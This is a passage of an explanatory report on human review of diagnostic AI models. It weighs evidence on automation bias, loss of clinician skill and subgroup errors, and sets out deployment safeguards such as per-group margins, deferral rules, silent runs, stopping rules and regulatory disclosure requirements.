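| Model alone, with the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Some of the loss occurred because participants did not tell the models enough. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that the first message left out important information in 16. Participants added details later in only seven of those. Patients may leave out symptoms because they do not know which ones matter.

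Participants also struggled to tell which of the models' suggestions were relevant. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were relevant, which is barely better than choosing among the suggestions at random. The models' inconsistency made this harder. Two participants described symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

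People using the models chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, around 43% of the time. They were less likely to name a relevant condition; the control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but tests without real people would not reliably show whether this had solved the problem. When the researchers replaced the participants with simulated patients, these did better than the real people, and their results poorly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard.

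#### Advice about skin images

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how people respond to right and wrong AI advice. They showed 623 people without medical training 12 images each and asked whether the mark on the skin was a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI model's advice was right for ten of the 12 images. Participants' accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it, still below the model's own 83.3%.

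Different participants saw different explanations of the advice. The last column, calculated from the published changes, shows how accurate a model must be for its advice to help more than it harms, if people respond to it as these participants did.

| Explanation | Change when AI was right, in points | Change when AI was wrong, in points | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prediction and confidence level | +8.6 | −14.6 | 63% |
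| Heat map of the important areas | +9.5 | −15.3 | 62% |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | 61% |
| Written by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | 61% |

The language model's explanations made both right and wrong advice more persuasive. They produced the largest overall gain in accuracy because the advice was usually right. But if a model were right for only half the patients in some subgroup, the same explanations would lower users' accuracy for that subgroup by about 4 points. The researchers had trained their model to perform similarly on light and dark skin, and its advice narrowed the gap in participants' accuracy between light and dark skin. In another study they cite, a model with 47% accuracy widened that gap among physicians.

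Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming the disease in an image. Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, and Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians "caught AI errors". According to Xu, clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while non-experts use the AI's explanation to form an opinion.

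That explanation is plausible, and medical students doing the same task relied on the AI more than the physicians did. But the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases without AI, so wrong advice could hardly lower their accuracy. The AI's advice was right in about 79% of cases, but the physicians' first diagnosis with AI was right in about 33%, so they seem to have rejected a lot of correct advice as well as wrong advice.

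Timing also made a difference. When physicians saw a language model's explanation before giving their own diagnosis, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which early suggestions improved accuracy and late ones had little effect. Both findings could be true, because a doctor who has already formed an opinion is less likely to change it in response to the AI, whether the AI is right or wrong.

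### Loss of skill

Clinicians who can catch a model's errors when it is introduced may get worse at it over time. Budzyń and colleagues reported evidence of this in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025. They studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. They looked only at examinations done without the AI, to see whether the doctors' own skills had changed. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

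The researchers did not randomise the patients, so those examined without AI may have differed between the two periods, and the doctors' workload may have changed too. The study also can't show whether the effect lasts. If the effect is real, it matters most when the AI is unavailable or wrong. Suppose a model is wrong in 14% of cases and doctors correct 40% of its errors. If that share fell by a fifth, about as much as adenoma detection fell, doctors would leave 9.5 errors per 100 patients uncorrected instead of 8.4. An audit done in the first month would miss this change.

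### Rare errors and small groups

The errors that matter most to the case against deployment are probably the hardest for a person to catch, because doctors learn how far to trust a model mainly from common cases. Model Y, the invented model described earlier, misses the disease in 10% of patients in the large group A and 50% in the small group B. A doctor who saw ten patients with the disease each year would see about one from group B. After ten years, the model would have missed about nine of the doctor's patients in A and five in B. Even if the doctor learned of every miss, the pattern would be hard to see, particularly if nobody had labelled the groups.

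Without Y, clinicians miss 20% of patients in B. To keep these patients as safe when Y is used, doctors reviewing its results would have to catch 60% of its misses. This should be easy if they examine each patient uninfluenced by the model and their errors are independent of its errors, because they would then find the disease in 80% of the patients it missed. But doctors and models tend to find the same cases hard, and the physicians studied by Zöller and colleagues got only 30% to 38% of a given model's misses right, even without seeing its answers. At that rate, patients in B would still be worse off than with clinicians alone.

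*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) helps separate shared blind spots from automation bias. Thirteen Spanish family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only about half. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% if they could not.

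More than two-thirds of the agreement with wrong advice might therefore have happened anyway. The remaining 17 points may be due to automation bias, although the difference was not statistically significant. Hiding the AI's answer until the doctor has given a diagnosis could reduce this bias, but it would not help with a disease that neither had considered. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, so the overlap may be smaller in ordinary practice. One of them works for the company that makes the assistant. Overall, one of the doctor's top three diagnoses was right in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62.3% without it.

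In the skin study, the AI tended to do better when signs of disease were subtle, while people did better when an image showed atypical symptoms or unexpected features. These observations come from a small number of examples, but they suggest that a reviewer can help when a patient looks unusual, and can help less when the patient looks ordinary and the model has failed for a hidden reason, such as a change of scanner.

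### When overriding the model lowers accuracy

Critics of human review can point to many of the same experiments. In the Barrett's oesophagus study, doctors would have made fewer errors by always following the AI. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted its advice in 395 of these and were right in 379. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in only 33. These rejections lowered accuracy overall if the AI was right in more than 33 of the 71 cases where the clinicians were wrong, which seems likely given how often it was right when they accepted its advice.

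This supports Emanuel and his co-authors' argument that doctors may make an accurate model's results worse. The argument is most convincing when the doctor and the model have the same information, the model is more accurate in every important subgroup, and its errors are no more harmful than the ones the doctor introduces. If a model were wrong in 0.6% of cases, a doctor who corrected every mistake but changed 1% of its right answers to wrong ones would still increase the number of errors.

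But the override sum counts every error equally, and review can reduce harm even if it lowers accuracy. In the Barrett's oesophagus study, the doctors corrected about 5 errors per 100 decisions and wrongly rejected correct advice in 16, so each correction would have to prevent about three times as much harm as each wrong rejection caused for review to break even. For the model that is wrong in 0.6% of cases, suppose that every error is severe and does 100 times as much harm as an error the doctor introduces. The doctor who wrongly overrides 1% of the model's correct answers would then reduce total harm by catching 2% of its errors.

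The case for human review is also stronger when the person has information the model lacks. A doctor at the bedside can listen to the heart, ask another question or notice that a patient looks much sicker than the record suggests. Most of these experiments removed that advantage by giving the person and the model the same images or text. They also removed the queues and interruptions of a working clinic, which make checking harder. Their results apply most directly to work such as reading scans, and are a weaker guide to how many errors a doctor would catch with the patient in the room.

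## Terms on which a model could be deployed

A hospital can set conditions on a model's use rather than accept it for everyone or refuse it. Each condition helps with a different part of the disagreement.

| Condition | Disagreement it addresses |
|---|---|
| A non-inferiority margin for every important group | Whether gains for most patients can justify losses for a few |
| Deferral to clinicians | Whether the model or the clinician should decide a given case |
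| Use restricted to patients for whom there is evidence | Whether some patients should wait until the model works for others |
| Silent running | Whether test results will hold at this hospital |
| Staged release with stopping rules | Whether to start before anyone can measure rare harms |

### A margin for every group

The Swedish screening trial set one non-inferiority margin for all women. A stricter rule would require a model to improve on clinicians overall and also stay within a margin in each group:

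1. Before the test, the hospital names the important groups and sets the largest acceptable loss of sensitivity and specificity in each.
2. The model and the clinicians assess the same patients separately.
3. Researchers calculate the difference between them in each group, with a confidence interval.
4. The model passes if it is better overall and no group's interval extends beyond the margin.

With a margin of 5 percentage points, model Y would fail because it loses 30 points of sensitivity in group B. Model X would pass if the test included enough patients.

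A model must pass in every named group, so naming more groups makes a safe model more likely to fail, without making an unsafe one more likely to pass. Suppose a model is exactly as sensitive as the clinicians in five separate groups, and the model and clinicians disagree on 10% of sick patients. With about 310 sick patients in a group, the model has an 80% chance of meeting a 5-point margin there, but only a 33% chance of meeting it in all five. Raising that 33% to 80% takes about 540 sick patients per group, which is more than many small groups have. The hospital then has to combine data with other hospitals, accept a wider margin, or treat the group as one for which it has no evidence.

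The right margin also depends on the measure. If clinicians wrongly recall 4% of healthy women, a 5-point loss of specificity would raise that to 9%, more than doubling the false alarms. Every new model should be compared with clinicians, because if each one only has to come within 5 points of the last, sensitivity could fall from 80% to 60% in four updates.

Alamoudi and colleagues suggest a simpler check for AI triage, which is to investigate when sensitivity differs by more than 5 percentage points between groups or falls below 80% in any of them. In their invented example, sensitivity ranges from 90% for white patients in the least deprived areas to 69% for ethnic minority patients in the most deprived. Overall sensitivity is about 83%, so checking only that figure would reveal no problem. But the check does not compare the model with clinicians, who might do even worse for the same patients.

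### Deferral to clinicians

Under deferral, the model answers only when its expected error is lower than the clinician's. Declining to answer whenever the model's confidence is low does not account for how well the clinician would do. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) trained models to take the human decision-maker's strengths into account. These models deferred more often for groups that the decision-maker judged reliably, and the combined decisions were more accurate than those made with models that only declined uncertain cases.

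Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, describe a medical version from Google called CoDoC. It needs only a model's scores, so a hospital can add it to a commercial product that it cannot retrain. It works as follows:

1. The hospital collects past cases with the model's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis.
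2. The program estimates how common each score is among sick and healthy patients, separately for those the clinicians flagged and those they cleared. It smooths these estimates so that a few odd cases do not determine the rule.
3. For each score, it calculates whether the model or the clinicians would give the better balance of sensitivity and specificity.
4. For a new patient, it uses the model's answer or sends the case to clinicians, depending on the score.

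Suppose the hospital gives sensitivity a weight of λ and specificity a weight of 1 − λ. If the model would clear a patient with score z, the best rule is to defer when

λ · P(z, clinician flags | sick) > (1 − λ) · P(z, clinician flags | healthy)

The left side is the benefit of catching the extra cases of disease that clinicians would find at that score, and the right side is the harm from their extra false alarms. The same reasoning applies in reverse when the model would flag the patient.

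Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on old mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers, with a third opinion if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, set to favour sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to favour specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

With the last setting, human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. The abstract reports 25% fewer false positives, although the specificities in the table imply a fall of about 20%. The setting that favours sensitivity was within the study's 5-point margin for specificity but would produce about 25% more false positives than the two readers.

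In a test of tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC improved three of five commercial models. For the two most accurate models, even a deferral rule fitted to the test answers could hardly improve on the model alone. Deferral helps only if the model's scores can be used to identify cases that clinicians are more likely to get right than the model is.

The British results also varied by age. Among women over 70, the model's specificity was significantly worse than the first reader's. CoDoC deferred more of these women's cases, even though it had no information about age, and recovered much of the lost specificity. But it still did not outperform the reader in this age group.

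All these results come from simulations on past cases, and Dvijotham and colleagues say prospective studies are needed. Clinicians who receive only the cases that are difficult for a model may work differently from those who made the original decisions. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that a similar approach, used in a later system for liver scarring, cut the need for radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92%.

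#### When deferral widens the gap

Suppose a hospital adds deferral to model Y, and clinicians miss 20% of the sick patients it sends them. In group A, the model defers 1,800 of 9,000 sick patients, including 800 of the 900 it would have missed. Clinicians miss 360 of the 1,800, and the model still misses the other 100, for a total of 460 missed patients in A.

The result in group B depends on whether the model's confidence is low when it is wrong. If it is, the model defers 800 of the 1,000 patients, including 480 of its 500 misses. If it is not, the model defers only 100 patients, including 10 of its misses, and confidently clears the other 490 misses.

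| | Misses in A | Misses in B | Total | Gap in miss rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 1,800 (20%) | 200 (20%) | 2,000 | 0 points |
| Model Y alone | 900 (10%) | 500 (50%) | 1,400 | 40 points |
| Deferral, good case | 460 (5%) | 180 (18%) | 640 | 13 points |
| Deferral, bad case | 460 (5%) | 510 (51%) | 970 | 46 points |

In the good case, both groups do better than with clinicians alone. In the bad case, deferral prevents 430 misses overall but leaves group B slightly worse off than with the model alone. The deferral rule would not detect this problem because, across both groups, the model misses 590 of the 8,100 sick patients it does not defer, or about 7%, well below the clinicians' 20%. A rule based on the average score can therefore fail group B just as the original model did.

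The example also assumes that clinicians find deferred patients no harder to diagnose than others. If clinicians missed 40% of the deferred patients in A, total misses there would be 820, not much below the model's 900.

Real models can be confidently wrong about particular groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested models that declined to answer when their confidence was low. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the worst-served group usually gained less than the others. In a language task, answering only the half of cases with the highest confidence raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. On photographs of faces, the worst-served group's accuracy fell as the models declined more cases.

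One dataset contained chest X-rays of patients with fluid around the lung. The patients at risk were those without a chest tube or other device, much like the patients with untreated collapsed lungs described earlier. When the models declined more cases, their accuracy for these patients sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell. Jones and colleagues measured accuracy only on the cases the models answered, so the results do not include any help that clinicians would give with the cases the models declined.

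Declining uncertain cases helped every group when the models had first been trained to perform similarly across groups. That training requires group labels. A hospital that has these labels should check the final results for all patients in each group, including those whose cases the model declined.

### Restricted use

If staff can recognise patients in group B on arrival, they can send all of them to clinicians whatever the model's score. In the bad case above, this would leave 460 misses in A and 200 in B.

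To restrict a model, a hospital lists the patients, equipment and settings for which the model has met its margins. The software checks each case against the list before showing a result, and patients whose cases fall outside it receive the usual care. The hospital also sets a date for reviewing the list, because the excluded patients might have benefited from the model.

A restriction also stops the hospital from learning how the model performs for the excluded people, unless the model keeps running for them with its results hidden.

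### Silent running

In a silent run, the hospital stores the model's answers for new patients without showing them to clinicians, then compares them with the clinicians' decisions and later diagnoses. Before starting, it fixes the model version and threshold and sets limits for the alarm rate, the share of unusable images and the results in each patient group. If the model exceeds a limit, the hospital changes the threshold or asks the developer for a correction, then repeats the run.

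The London mammography study showed that a silent run can reveal a bad threshold within weeks, but measuring missed disease takes much longer. A hospital that sees 50 sick patients a year from a small group would need six years to collect 300 cases, while 20 such hospitals together could collect them in under four months.

The hospital must also decide in advance what to do if the silent model flags a patient whom clinicians are about to send home. Ignoring a credible warning could harm the patient, but acting on it means the run is no longer silent. As a compromise, a separate clinician could review only the most urgent disagreements and record each intervention.

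### Staged release and stopping rules

After a silent run, the hospital can show the model's answers in one department, then in several, and expand only if the results stay within agreed limits. Under a stopping rule, the hospital decides in advance which results will lead it to pause the model and who has the authority to do so.

A stopping rule limits the harm a model can do but does not prevent it. Suppose clinicians make 2 severe errors per 1,000 patients, and the hospital will pause a model if it makes 12 severe errors within its first 3,000 patients. A model as safe as the clinicians would have about a 2% chance of triggering the pause. A model that makes 6 severe errors per 1,000 patients would have about a 94% chance of triggering it, typically after about 2,000 patients. By then it would have made 12 severe errors, whereas clinicians would have made about 4.

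This protection is weaker when outcomes arrive late. If the hospital sees 1,000 patients a month and takes three months to confirm an error, another 3,000 patients will pass through before it can react. At that rate, a breast-screening service that waited 39 months for cancer diagnoses, as in the CoDoC study, would screen another 39,000 women. Hospitals can watch faster signals, such as the alarm rate and how often clinicians reject the model's advice. A change in either can reveal a faulty update, but both may stay the same when the model and the clinicians miss the same disease.

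### Buying a chest X-ray model

*Refined Exclusion in Medical AI* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these conditions in the example of a hospital considering a model that finds urgent abnormalities on chest X-rays. The paper uses "refined exclusion" for a situation in which a model looks successful overall, its errors or uncertainties fall mainly on groups for which there is too little evidence, and the responsible organisations do not respond adequately.

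Before the purchase, the company supplies sensitivity and missed-case rates for each group, with confidence intervals, and describes the hospitals and machines in its test data. It also states the limits on the model's use and explains how it will handle updates. The hospital then tests the model on its own scanners and patients. If a group has too few cases, the hospital's AI committee records that it lacks evidence instead of assuming the model is safe. It may require extra review by radiologists for that group, or stop the model from prioritizing those patients' X-rays by itself.

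The hospital introduces the model in stages and monitors missed cases, delays and how often radiologists overrule it. If a patient complains of repeated errors, staff identify the model version involved and look for similar cases. A single severe event or a cluster of similar events triggers a formal review. The committee can then add safeguards, require recalibration, narrow the model's use or pause it. An update needs its own evidence for each group and a plan for restoring the previous version.

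The proposal's main strength is that it connects missing evidence to a decision and to someone with the authority to make it. But Lee and colleagues offer it as a framework that still needs testing, and they set no numerical limits because the right ones depend on the use. Extra review protects patients only if radiologists catch the errors, and they often don't.

Monitoring would be fairly easy if this model only changed the order in which radiologists read X-rays. A radiologist would still read each one and would find most of the model's misses, but later than if the model had flagged them. If the hospital let the model clear X-rays that nobody else read, staff would have to re-read a sample of them or wait for patients to return to find its misses.

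### What regulators ask for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much diagnostic software as a medical device. In January 2025 it published draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, asking companies to report performance in relevant groups and to plan how they will monitor a model after release. The draft includes an example of a model card, a short summary of a model's purpose, data and performance. It is not binding, and the FDA has placed the final version on the lower-priority B-list of its guidance agenda.

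Under the FDA's final guidance on updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a company can describe planned changes in advance, along with how it will test them and assess their effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application for each one.

The European Union's AI Act adds duties to the existing rules for medical devices. Developers of high-risk systems, which include many diagnostic models, must use sufficiently representative data and check it for bias. They must design the system so that people can oversee it and remain aware of automation bias, and they must monitor it in use. Where appropriate, their instructions must state how the system performs for specific groups. Under the Act's original timetable, these duties apply to medical devices from August 2027, but the European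 Commission proposed a delay in late 2025.

In Great Britain, rules in force since June 2025 require manufacturers to monitor their medical devices in use and report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. The rules are not specific to AI, and incident reports are a poor way to find systematic failures because someone must first notice a missed diagnosis and connect it to the model.

None of these rules sets a general non-inferiority margin for each group of patients, so a hospital that wants one has to make it a condition of purchase.

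### What companies disclose

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined public summaries for 691 AI devices that the FDA cleared between 1995 and July 2023. Only 60 of those summaries, or 8.7%, reported performance separately for any group.

| Results reported by | Devices | Share of all 691 |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 49 | 7.1% |
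| Age | 37 | 5.4% |
| Race or ethnicity | 17 | 2.5% |

The share of devices with publicly reported results for any group rose from 2.5% for those cleared before 2021 to 19.3% for those cleared later. The FDA may have received more evidence than the public summaries contain.

Some companies describe the patients in their tests without giving separate results for each group. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of FDA-approved devices in which fewer than 4% reported race or ethnicity, fewer than 19% reported age groups and fewer than 1% reported socioeconomic factors such as income. Reporting seems to have improved. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 15.5% of summaries for the 168 devices authorised in 2024 reported race or ethnicity. It also found that 16.7% of the devices had a change control plan.

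Evidence of how devices affect patients' health is rarer still. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* describes an August 2026 study of 1,357 authorised devices. Companies had tested only three of them for this effect before authorisation.

Journal articles usually don't supply the missing subgroup data either. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 studies of commercial radiology products. Only 77 gave both results and patient numbers for groups defined by sex, age or ethnicity, and more recent studies were not significantly more likely to report group results.

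Walston and colleagues also calculate how much a published average could hide. If a group makes up a share x of the patients with the disease and overall sensitivity is S, the lowest possible sensitivity in that group is

1 − (1 − S)/x

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. For a model with 84% overall sensitivity, sensitivity in women could be as low as 66% if they made up 47% of the cases. For an ethnic group with 14% of the cases, it could be zero.
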